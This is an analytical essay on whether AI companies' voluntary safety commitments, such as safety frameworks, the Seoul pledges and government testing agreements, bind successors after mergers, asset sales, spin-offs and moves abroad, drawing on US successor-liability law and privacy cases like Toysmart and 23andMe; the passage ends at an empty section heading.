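# Whether AI Safety Commitments Survive Corporate Spin-offs and Jurisdictional Splits

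## How AI companies make safety commitments and how companies split

A safety commitment is a promise by an AI company about the safety of its models. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, have made such commitments since 2023. They publish policies on dangerous capabilities, sign pledges at international summits, limit who may use certain models and agree to let government institutes test them. These companies also sell shares, merge, split up, form joint ventures and move between countries. A commitment usually names one company, so a change to that company raises the question of whether anyone still owes the commitment, and to whom.

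The law treats a company as a legal person, which means that it can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, separately from its shareholders. An AI model is stored as weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Weights are files, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, and a seller can keep a copy of what it sells. The company that makes a safety commitment normally holds the weights at first, but restructuring can leave the commitment with one company and the weights with another.

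### Kinds of commitment

The most detailed kind of safety commitment is the safety framework, a company's published document on how it tests models for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first in September 2023. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. A model reaches one of the policy's thresholds when it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For models past that threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining protections that include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content), rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and security controls. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says it will keep revising it.

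By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that studies how to evaluate AI models. All twelve policies include measures against misuse of a released model, eleven cover the security of weights, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve also provide for their own revision, so a buyer who adopted one word for word could still rewrite it later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores twelve published frameworks, gives a hypothetical company that adopted every leading practice of its peers 54 per cent, three times the median. Its assessors found many commitments too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company had kept them. When outsiders can't determine this before a sale, they have no baseline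 for judging the new owner.

A signed pledge is usually shorter, and several companies make it together. The most important example here is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

Access controls are rules on who may use a model, obtain its weights or work on it. Under its policy, Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the classifiers that screen everyone else. If the model is sold, the people who decide which users to trust may work for a different company.

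In a testing agreement, a developer lets a government institute or other outside body evaluate its models. Four large developers agreed to testing before release at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The institute could not test the models without that access, so testing depended on each developer's continuing cooperation.

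Finally, a legislature can turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty. California's SB 53, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Anthropic announced its framework for complying with the law in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), shortly before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. This framework is separate from the one Anthropic maintains voluntarily, which a new owner would be freer to change.

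### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge jointly, and the UK government published it online as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024. Under its central commitment, each signatory was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces all eight numbered paragraphs of the commitments. Signatories agree to assess a model's risks across its lifecycle, including before deployment. They also agree to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and decide in advance what they will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The remaining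 paragraphs cover investment in better methods, internal responsibility for the work, public transparency, and the role of outsiders in assessing risks. Signatories may change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons.

Sixteen companies signed in May 2024. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that four more joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The table lists both groups, along with their publication record from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list that covers all twenty.

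| What the company has published | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A framework that METR counts as a frontier safety policy | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung Electronics (a framework for AI that runs on devices) | None |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |

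The twelve companies in the top row are the ones METR counted in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's grading of AI companies, covers seven of the twenty signatories and uses evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. It found no change in which of them had published frameworks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had, while Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had not. The index lists implementation as still in progress at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. All three Chinese signatories are in the bottom row. Two other large Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, never signed.

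The Seoul text contains no clause on successors, subsidiaries or sales. Its commitments apply to "organisations", which it does not define, and practice has been loose. For example, Google signed, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published the framework. Anyone arguing that the pledge covers a sale would probably start with the promise to assess risks across a model's lifecycle, since a transfer to a new owner is arguably part of that lifecycle, but this argument is limited. The text does not define "deploy" either, so it is unclear whether handing the weights to a buyer counts as deployment. The passages on protecting weights cover cybersecurity, insider threats and security controls, not a sale that the company has approved.

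The pledge refers to geography through the term "home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where signatories have their headquarters. Signatories agree to seek their home government's input on risk thresholds, where appropriate, and to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies, including that government. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would therefore have a new home government to consult and share these details with, and the pledge would not require it to inform the old one.

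### How a company changes shape

Take an imaginary developer, Alder, that has trained a model, owns the weights and has published a safety framework.

If Alder's investors sell their shares, different people choose its directors, but Alder still owns the weights and its name is still on the framework. A stock market flotation has a similar effect, although the company usually issues new shares as well. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion. On 2 December, the newest version of the framework on Anthropic's policy page was still the one from July. Two weeks is too short to show much, but the example illustrates how a company's owners can change while the company that wrote the framework stays the same.

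A merger combines two companies into one. The surviving company holds the model weights, and if Alder is not the survivor, it ceases to exist. In many American deals, the buyer instead forms a subsidiary and merges it into the company being bought. Alder would then survive under a new parent and keep its weights. News reports tend to call both kinds of deal a "merger", so readers can't tell from the word alone which company holds the weights.

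In an asset sale, the buyer acquires specific property, here the model's weights, but not the company that owned it. Alder still exists and may still have its framework on its website, but it may have no model to apply the framework to. Unless the contract forbids it, Alder may also keep a copy of the weights. Two companies then hold the same model, but only Alder has made commitments about it.

In a spin-off, part of Alder becomes a legally independent company, often with its shares given to Alder's own shareholders. The separation agreement determines which company gets the model. Alder may transfer the weights to the new company, or keep them and license them to it. In a joint venture, Alder and a partner set up a third company and share its ownership. Alder may again either transfer the weights or license them, and an outsider could not tell which from a chart of who owns the venture.

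In a licence-and-hire deal, a larger company pays to use Alder's technology and hires its staff, but does not buy Alder. Alder still owns the model, though the larger company may have a working copy. The people who ran Alder's safety tests now work for the larger company, which owns whatever they train next. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection AI in March 2024, two months before both companies signed the Seoul commitments. Microsoft has since published a framework, but Inflection is one of the six signatories that have not.

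Redomiciling moves a company's legal home to another country. Some countries let a foreign company re-register and remain the same legal person, so Alder would still hold the model. Where this isn't allowed, the owners set up a new company abroad. That company can buy Alder's shares, which leaves the weights with Alder under a foreign parent, or buy Alder's assets and hold the weights itself. A company's headquarters can also be in a different country from its legal home. If Alder moved its executives abroad but kept its registration where it was, its home government would change under the Seoul definition.

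The last kind of change involves no outside party. Alder moves some of its researchers from an office in one country to an office in another. The weights still belong to Alder, although a local subsidiary may become the researchers' employer. The move changes who can access the model, where they access it from, and which country's laws they work under. It would not matter under a framework that covers only the testing and release of models, but it might determine how an access control applies.

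### Four questions for every case

To follow a commitment through any of these changes, an outsider needs to establish four things.

The signatory of a safety commitment may be a parent company, a subsidiary or a laboratory that is not a separate legal entity. If Alder's parent signed a pledge and then sold Alder, the parent is still the signatory, even though Alder, which never signed, does the AI work.

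When an AI company splits, its shares, model weights, staff and headquarters can each move separately. Someone who buys only the weights gets a model without the people who know how it behaved in testing. An employer who hires only the staff gets that knowledge but may have no right to the old model.

A successor, the company that holds the business or asset after a split, can publish the old framework under its own name, replace it with a weaker or stronger one, or publish nothing. If it publishes nothing, it may regard the old framework as still in force, or nobody there may have thought about it. Only a dated document in the successor's name settles whether the framework still applies.

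A public authority can enforce a statutory duty, and the other party can normally enforce a contract. If a company breaks a voluntary framework, people who have read it can complain, and customers and staff can leave. The Seoul commitments are closer to a voluntary framework than to a contract, because they provide for public explanations and confidential sharing with governments but not for inspections or penalties.

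## Three views on whether commitments carry over

Companies, regulators, legislators and watchdog groups have all taken positions on how a restructuring affects earlier promises, but almost always about a single deal, and often about privacy or national security. Few have written about AI safety commitments in general. Their statements suggest three views. The continuity view is that a commitment carries over because the staff, documents and reputation behind it do. The lapse view is that a promise binds only the company that made it, and a restructuring is an easy time to drop it. The drafting view is that an obligation survives only if its drafters attached it to the owner, the asset or the territory. Some of the people quoted here support more than one view.

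### The continuity view

On one view, a safety commitment continues until somebody decides to end it, because much of it consists of working habits. The staff who tested models before a deal usually test them afterwards, with the same thresholds and software, and the safety framework stays on the website. The reorganised company also still needs to keep customers and recruit researchers, so breaking an old promise would harm it about as much as before.

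When a restructuring closes, companies tend to say that their mission carries over. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit. Board chair Taylor announced the change in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), writing that OpenAI "remains a nonprofit dedicated to that same mission". A month earlier, Taylor had described the nonprofit as "holding the authority that guides our future" in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025). When the rocket company SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI, xAI told its staff that its mission was "unchanged", according to Briefly's *XAI shares Q&A with staff on what they can expect*, which summarizes a press report.

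These statements are mostly about missions. A mission such as OpenAI's, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, is so broad that a company could keep it and still rewrite every threshold in its safety framework. Better support comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a watchdog campaign critical of the restructuring. It reports that OpenAI's safety framework stayed in effect and that the chair of the company's safety committee testified that the committee had made two formal requests to delay a model. The campaign doesn't know when those requests were made, so they may predate the restructuring.

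The continuity view also has a legal form, which comes from privacy law. In 2014 Facebook was buying the messaging service WhatsApp, which had promised its users more privacy than Facebook promised its own. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, wrote to both companies that users could rely on those promises remaining in full effect. If the promises were broken, both companies could be violating the federal law against unfair and deceptive practices. *Acquisitions Don't Nullify Prior Privacy Promises* (2014), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes the regulator's position that both companies "would continue to be bound by them" and adds that both had said essentially nothing would change.

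A supporter of this view can ask why safety promises should be treated differently from privacy promises. One reason is that WhatsApp's users handed over their data because of the company's promise, and they could agree to release the company from it. IAPP's *Keeping Promises*, an article from a privacy professionals' association, interprets the FTC's cases as suggesting that a new owner may need existing customers' consent before using their data differently. A promise to withhold a dangerous model mainly protects people who have never dealt with the developer. It is hard to say which of them relied on the promise, or whose consent would release a buyer from it. A business that bought access to a model because of the developer's safety framework would be more like WhatsApp's users.

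### The lapse view

The lapse view is based on the fact that the buyer of Alder's model never made Alder's promise. Journalists can report a broken promise if Alder abandons its own framework, but not if the buyer never adopts it. A restructuring therefore makes a commitment easier to drop, at a time when lawyers are rewriting the company's documents anyway.

Two American legislators make the argument most forcefully in House Select Committee on the CCP's *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi Probe Sequoia's PRC High-Tech Investments* (2023), a letter about the plan by Sequoia Capital, an American investment firm, to separate from its Chinese arm, now called HongShan. Sequoia had screened its affiliates' investments for national security risks since 2022. The legislators wrote that HongShan "appears likely to scrap" the screening and would have "a free hand" to put American money into Chinese companies.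 They reasoned that the screening came from the American partner and would end when the two separated. As an independent foreign firm, HongShan would also escape investment restrictions that the US Treasury was preparing. The legislators wrote before the split, so they could only predict what HongShan would do, and HongShan does not train frontier models. They also called the split "a step in the right direction" because less American expertise would reach Chinese companies, which suggests that a separation can remove a safeguard while reducing some of the risk it addressed.

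Critics of TikTok's American joint venture make a related complaint. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator, objects that the Chinese company ByteDance licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture, although Congress had wanted to end any operational relationship between them. He calls the venture's safeguards vague and says it disclosed little about them in its first four months. His objection is to new terms that outsiders can't check, rather than to the loss of an old promise. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, accuses TikTok of backing out of a public roundtable in the committee's *TikTok Breaks Commitment to Publicly Answer Questions* (2026). TikTok had agreed to attend during talks held after the spin-off, so the accusation concerns the new venture's openness more than any earlier promises. Both cases concern data and recommendations and involve no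 frontier model.

The closest evidence about an AI developer is Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which records that OpenAI had reserved governance of AGI for the nonprofit and had capped investors' profits, and that neither arrangement survived. The campaign suggests that nonprofit governance of AGI would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to go public. This points to a narrower and more plausible version of the lapse view, in which a restructuring removes only the commitments that make it harder to raise money.

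### The drafting view

The same statement also supports the drafting view. It calls the final structure much better than OpenAI's first proposal and credits the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who attached conditions before agreeing not to object. OpenAI can't weaken those conditions without risking legal action. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles, promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. The new corporation adopted the Charter, but Not For Private Gain argues that this promise isn't legally binding because it was left out of the certificate of incorporation.

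The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) shows how wording can affect whether commitments carry over. On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission, and this rule extends to decisions by the safety committee "or any successor committee thereto". The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to moving either headquarters out of California. While the nonprofit holds its special class of shares, the corporation also needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell material assets. Disputes go to a named court in San Francisco. These terms provide warning and a veto before a sale, but the memorandum applies only to its parties, so it would not by itself impose any duty on a company that bought OpenAI's model weights.

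A privacy regulator drew a similar distinction when the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt. The company had promised that, after a sale, its privacy statement "will apply to your Personal Information as transferred to the new entity". Ferguson (2025), then the FTC's chairman, wrote to the officials overseeing the bankruptcy that the company had to keep such promises, which sounds like the continuity view. But he also asked that any purchaser "expressly agree to be bound", a request that would have been unnecessary if the old promise certainly bound the buyer. An AI company could easily add a sentence like 23andMe's to its safety framework.

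Drafters can also attach a rule to the model or to the owner. New York's legislature attached its rules to the model in the version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that it passed in June 2025. According to *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, anyone who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model would have counted as its "large developer" and taken on the duties.

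Anthropic bases one of its access controls on ownership. It had barred use of its services in certain countries, but companies based there kept gaining access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the ban to organisations those companies control, "regardless of where they operate". The ban covers any organisation they more than half own, directly or indirectly. A smaller stake may also give them control, though an outsider would find that harder to establish.

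The legislators who predicted that HongShan would drop its screening held the lapse view, but the remedy they proposed fits the drafting view. They wanted rules to cover both a foreign fund's investments and the American institutions that supply its money.

The weakness of the drafting view is that it relies on drafters to foresee the deal. A clause about mergers may not cover a licence-and-hire deal, and a clause that nobody enforces may do less than a stable safety team with no clause. The view explains what a court would uphold much better than it explains what staff will do right after a sale.

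### Where the views part

The views differ on five points, beginning with enforcement. Supporters of continuity can cite the FTC's letters. On the other side, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of AI governance arrangements, finds no forum where AI laboratories must justify their safety decisions and notes that they revise their commitments unilaterally. Enforcement depends largely on whether a court would treat a safety framework as a representation to customers, like a privacy policy, or as a statement of current intentions.

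It is also disputed whom the statutes cover. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) gives California's definition of a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to. On a literal reading, a company that only buys finished weights has trained nothing, which favours the lapse view. A buyer that trains the model further has a weaker case for lapse, because California counts later modifications towards the computing threshold. In New York, an amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the original article. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 also defines a developer as the person who trained the model, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But large frontier developers must also renew a disclosure statement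 "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred", according to the text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Because this duty falls on the developer, it is unclear whether a buyer that trained nothing must file.

The disagreement over safety bodies is partly about what survival means. OpenAI's safety committee kept its formal power to halt a release, and the California Attorney General has written confirmation of that power. The Not For Private Gain campaign doubts that the committee can use it well. The committee's members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 the campaign found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the corporation they were supposed to oversee. OpenAI hadn't published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, and the campaign asked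 the company to confirm that the committee's rights "will survive the IPO". In the legal sense, a power survives if it still exists on paper, but whether the committee would stop a dangerous release also depends on its staff, its access to information and its independence.

Whether borders change the rules depends on the kind of commitment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that voluntary commitments impose no jurisdictional constraints, although companies deploy frontier models globally. A defender of continuity could welcome this, since a promise with no territorial limit need not end when a company moves its headquarters. Security specialists focus more on which government can give the company orders. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), an American think tank, argues that ByteDance's continuing relationship with the TikTok venture matters because ByteDance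 remains subject to Chinese national security law. Anthropic makes the same argument about companies under Chinese control, wherever they operate.

A government can also base a rule on people's nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes an American directive on foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, without trying to separate customers by nationality. Under a rule like that, a researcher's nationality could matter more than the location of the office.

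The last dispute is over why companies weaken their commitments. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a group that tracks such commitments, Gallagher blames competition. A company that pauses loses ground to rivals that don't, so the pressure to weaken a promise grows with the money at stake. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such frameworks "once they become inconvenient". *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, gives a small example from Anthropic. Without any sale or merger, the company removed a commitment to delete model weights in certain security situations. Its announcement covered the removal of hard unilateral commitments as a class but didn't mention this one.

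If competition is the cause, a promise that disappears after a merger might have disappeared anyway. To show otherwise, a supporter of the lapse view would need evidence that restructured companies drop more commitments than comparable companies that don't restructure. But the two explanations overlap. According to Gallagher, Hermle and Leicht argue that the investors and computing suppliers who fund frontier AI won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. A restructuring often brings in such investors or gives them more power, so it may be one way competitive pressure affects a safety framework.

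## Whether a voluntary promise binds a new owner

The continuity and lapse views imply opposite things about what a buyer owes, and American law supports each view for a different kind of deal. Each kind of deal has a default rule that a contract or statute can change. A buyer can take on or avoid a seller's obligations through its choice of deal structure, even if it ends up running the same business with the same people.

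### Default rules for mergers, share sales and asset sales

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Status, rights, liabilities, of constituent and surviving or resulting corporations following merger* (2025), when two corporations merge, the "debts, liabilities and duties" of both attach automatically to the surviving corporation, and anyone who could enforce them before can enforce them against the survivor. The merger doesn't strengthen these obligations, however. If nobody could have sued Alder, the imaginary developer, for departing from its safety framework, the merger doesn't give anyone that right.

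After a share sale, the company that made the promise still exists and still owes it, so nothing needs to transfer. Its contracts also continue, though a change-of-control clause typically lets the other party end the contract or withhold consent when the owner changes. But owning Alder's shares doesn't normally make the buyer responsible for Alder's obligations. If the buyer has its own AI laboratory, that laboratory can keep releasing models under its own rules. The buyer also chooses Alder's directors, who can revise the framework the day after the sale.

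In an asset sale, by contrast, the buyer is presumed to owe only what it agrees to take on. West explains in *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability* that companies buy assets instead of shares to leave unwanted liabilities with the seller. Courts recognise four exceptions, known together as successor liability, and a California appeal court quoted the usual list in *Lundell v. Sidney Machine Tool Co* (1987). The buyer becomes liable if it expressly or impliedly assumed the obligation, if the deal amounted to a de facto merger, if the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller, or if the seller transferred its assets fraudulently to escape its debts.

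A New York dispute over unpaid rent shows how broadly courts can apply the mere-continuation exception. After the British maker of Hunter rubber boots collapsed in 2023, two companies bought the assets of its American subsidiary but didn't take over the subsidiary's office lease. The subsidiary soon stopped paying rent, and the landlord sued the buyers. A trial court dismissed the claim because the buyers had never assumed the lease, but an appeal court revived it in 2025. The judges considered whether substantially all the assets had moved, whether the seller had in effect ceased to exist, and whether the buyers used nearly the same name, kept any officers or employees, and carried on the same business. The ruling only lets the case go to trial, but West points out that nearly any sale of a whole business has all five features.

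Other states would treat the same deal differently. A Texas statute has abolished the exceptions for mere continuation and de facto merger. Delaware's courts require the buyer to be the same legal entity as the seller, and they look for shared officers, directors or shareholders and for only one company remaining after the deal. New Jersey appears to follow New York in not requiring common ownership or management. If a rival bought Alder's weights, name and offices, hired its researchers, and left Alder to dissolve, an Alder creditor would have a good argument against the rival in New York, a weak one in Delaware and almost none in Texas.

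California goes further for defective products. In *Ray v. Alad*, an earlier case discussed in *Lundell*, the state's supreme court held a manufacturer's successor strictly liable even though none of the four exceptions applied. A person injured by an AI model might make the same argument, if a court accepted that the model was a product. Winning would bring damages, but it wouldn't require the buyer to run Alder's safety tests.

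All these rules transfer existing obligations. Hunter's landlord had a signed lease, but a member of the public who has read Alder's safety framework has no comparable agreement.

### Whether a safety framework is an obligation at all

A contract normally requires an exchange, in which each side gives or promises something to get something from the other. Alder's framework doesn't meet this requirement on its own, because Alder posts it online, no reader pays for it or signs it, and Alder reserves the right to revise it. Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, American courts sometimes enforce a promise without an exchange when somebody reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. But a reader would struggle to show that it was reasonable to rely on a document Alder can change at any time.

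Alder could turn the framework into a contractual duty by writing it into an agreement with a customer. A hospital, for example, might ask Alder to promise to follow the framework for as long as the hospital uses the model. The hospital could enforce that promise, and the default rules for mergers, share sales and asset sales would determine whether it bound a buyer. The public would benefit only while the hospital cared about the clause, and the hospital could give it up in return for a discount.

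A voluntary promise might also be enforced through consumer protection law, which doesn't require a contract. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In general, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If Alder told customers that it tested whether every model could help with biological weapons, but had quietly stopped doing so, the FTC could at least argue that Alder had deceived them. The argument would be harder to make if Alder had only stated an intention and then announced a change of plan.

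The nearest precedents involve privacy policies. Companies write these policies themselves, publish them and reserve the right to change them, as they do with safety frameworks. American authorities have had to decide several times what happens to a privacy policy when the company is for sale.

### Toysmart, WhatsApp and 23andMe

Toysmart sold educational toys online and collected customers' names, addresses and shopping preferences, along with their children's names and birthdates. From September 1999 its privacy policy promised never to share this information with third parties. When the company ran into financial trouble, it tried to sell everything it owned, including the customer database. The FTC sued in July 2000 to stop the sale of the data.

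Under the settlement they reached that month, Toysmart could sell the database only together with the whole website. The buyer had to be in a related market and expressly agree to become Toysmart's successor for the customer information. It also had to follow Toysmart's policy and get customers' consent before using their existing data for a new purpose. If the bankruptcy court did not approve such a sale or reorganisation within a year, Toysmart had to destroy the data.

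The commissioners split three to two over these terms. Orson Swindle, who voted against them, wrote that the promise ruled out any sale because "'never' really means never". According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, several state attorneys general also objected that even a sale on the FTC's terms would break their consumer protection laws. Toysmart received only one bid, from Disney, and withdrew the data from auction. In January 2001 a Disney subsidiary that owned 60 per cent of Toysmart agreed to pay the creditors $50,000 so that it could destroy the database, as Bronski, Chen and colleagues report in *FTC vs. Toysmart* (2001). No buyer operated under the FTC's conditions, so the case is evidence of what a regulator will demand from a successor but not of whether the successor will comply.

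After Facebook bought WhatsApp, WhatsApp was still the company that had made the promises, and it wasn't bankrupt. The FTC's 2014 letter warned that Facebook could be liable too, partly because Facebook had settled deception charges in 2011. The resulting order required Facebook to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings.

According to the FTC's announcement, the letter also said the companies needed users' affirmative consent before making material changes to how they used data they had already collected. For data they collected later, the letter only recommended letting users opt out of changes. Neither company had to accept a new condition. The letter came from the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau and carries less weight than a court ruling.

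If regulators drew the same line for AI, a buyer would have to honour Alder's framework for models Alder had already released, but would be much freer with the next model it trained. Developers replace their leading models often, so this protection wouldn't last long.

The sale of 23andMe, which filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, led to a full judgment from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. *In re 23andMe Holding Co.* recounts that in every version of its privacy statement since 2007, the company had promised that the statement would apply to any buyer and warned that it might sell customers' data with the business. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that 23andMe co-founder Anne Wojcicki had created to make the purchase, won the bidding at $305 million.

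The FTC's chairman had asked that any buyer expressly agree to the old promises, and TTAM did. It adopted the privacy policy in effect on the day of the bankruptcy filing and agreed to let customers delete their data or opt out of research in perpetuity. It also agreed not to share personal information with insurers, accepted limits on future sales and mergers, and planned an independent privacy advisory board.

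Five states still opposed the deal, because their genetic privacy laws generally require a customer's separate consent before a testing company transfers genetic data to somebody else. The purchase agreement contained three routes to the same result:

- 23andMe could sell its assets straight to a TTAM subsidiary, which was the route most likely to require customers' consent.
- TTAM could become the owner of 23andMe itself through a bankruptcy reorganisation. No data would move, so the state laws wouldn't apply.
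- 23andMe could transfer its assets to a new subsidiary of its own and then sell that subsidiary to TTAM.

23andMe chose to create the subsidiary. The judge held that moving data to a wholly owned subsidiary, as part of keeping the business going, didn't require consent. Selling the subsidiary didn't require consent either, because the state laws didn't restrict who could own a testing company. The states complained that 23andMe had avoided the consent requirement by changing the form of the deal. The judge found this argument reasonable but not decisive.

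The judge also reasoned that if the court required customers to opt in, the parties would probably switch to the reorganisation, which needed no consent and to which TTAM's additional privacy undertakings didn't apply. Customers would then have less protection than under the deal the states opposed. Similarly, a rule that covers only transfers of model weights might encourage a buyer to purchase the whole AI company, perhaps on worse terms for the public.

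In applying the bankruptcy rule, the judge considered only 23andMe's formal privacy policy in effect on the filing date. A court-appointed privacy ombudsman had argued that the policy included everything the company had told customers about privacy over the years, on its website, in its blogs and elsewhere. The judge accepted that a company might take advantage of this narrower reading by amending its policy just before bankruptcy, but thought the harm would be limited because other laws still applied. A voluntary safety framework may have no other law behind it, so a developer that weakened its framework shortly before a sale could do more damage.

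A federal appeals court refused California's request to halt the sale, according to *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*, an announcement by 23andMe's lawyers, Paul, Weiss. In July 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general settled its claims over a 2023 data breach for $18 million, which the bankruptcy estate pays. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Ellison reaches multistate settlement of bankruptcy claims against 23andMe* (2026), adds that the sale terms contained many security requirements that the states would probably have sought from 23andMe itself. The buyer took on these future duties because it had agreed to them in writing.

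At a 2025 U.S. Senate hearing, one speaker warned that whoever bought 23andMe could change its privacy policy "on a whim". TTAM's written undertakings partly address that risk. But the judge conceded that a court can't guarantee the data's safety after a sale closes, although the buyer can still be regulated and sued.

### How far privacy precedents apply to safety

Privacy promises bind buyers partly because companies obtain the data by making those promises. Mozelle Thompson, an FTC commissioner who voted for the Toysmart settlement, argued that Toysmart had built its database by making a promise to its customers, so that "the company's lack of success does not extinguish this important obligation". The FTC's chairman reasoned similarly about 23andMe, writing that users had relied on its promises when they handed over sensitive data, according to JD Supra's *The FTC Addresses 23andMe's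 Bankruptcy*. Companies don't obtain model weights this way. Alder produced its weights with computing power, training data and researchers, and would have them even if it had never published a framework. A buyer can plausibly argue that nobody supplied the weights in return for a safety promise.

A buyer of customer data can also change the terms if the consumers who received the promise agree, according to FTC staff guidance in Benton Institute's *Mergers and privacy promises*. Alder's buyer has no such group to ask. A public body could decide on the public's behalf, but only if a statute or settlement first gave it that role.

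The authorities also had more leverage in two of the three privacy cases than they would have over most AI deals. Toysmart and 23andMe were bankrupt and needed a court's approval to sell, which gave regulators a chance to object in court and buyers a reason to offer concessions. WhatsApp was solvent, and regulators sent a warning letter about its sale. A successful AI company can usually sell itself without a court's approval, although competition authorities may review the deal.

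The comparison is strongest for the buyer's own statements to customers. If the buyer leaves Alder's framework on its website and sells access to the model, customers may assume the framework describes the buyer's current practice. The FTC could then accuse the buyer of deception without relying on successor liability. The buyer can avoid most of that risk by publicly withdrawing the framework before releasing anything new, so deception law gives it more reason to be honest about its safety practices than to keep Alder's.

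A cautious seller could still use terms like those in the Toysmart settlement. Alder could agree to sell its weights only together with its safety systems, and only to a developer that expressly adopts its framework, and to delete the weights if no such buyer appears. Deletion would be expensive for a company whose weights are its main asset, and few boards would volunteer for that condition.

### Government testing agreements

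Unlike a framework, a testing agreement has a second party that can complain when testing stops. In the United States that party is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The newer agreements provide for evaluations before deployment and other research.

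CAISI has also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. A change of government can therefore change testing terms even when the developer keeps the same owner.

The effect of a sale on a testing agreement depends on the agreement's legal form. NIST uses the word "agreements", which can describe enforceable contracts or memoranda of understanding, which record the parties' intentions and usually have no legal force. A contract would follow the default rules, subject to any clause on change of control or on assignment (the transfer of a contract to another party). If the document has no legal force, CAISI would depend on the new owner's willingness to cooperate, as it did on the old owner's.

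An agreement's coverage can also depend on which entity it names. Google signed the Seoul commitments, but NIST's announcement names Google DeepMind. If Google trained a model outside Google DeepMind, the two undertakings might not cover it in the same way.

Britain's testing body is the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. The delays in access after the Bletchley Park summit happened even without a change of owner. After a sale, the institute would keep its earlier results, but they would become less useful as the buyer trained the model further. It would need access from the buyer to test the new versions, and a voluntary arrangement with the seller wouldn't oblige the buyer to provide it.

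### Alder in four deals

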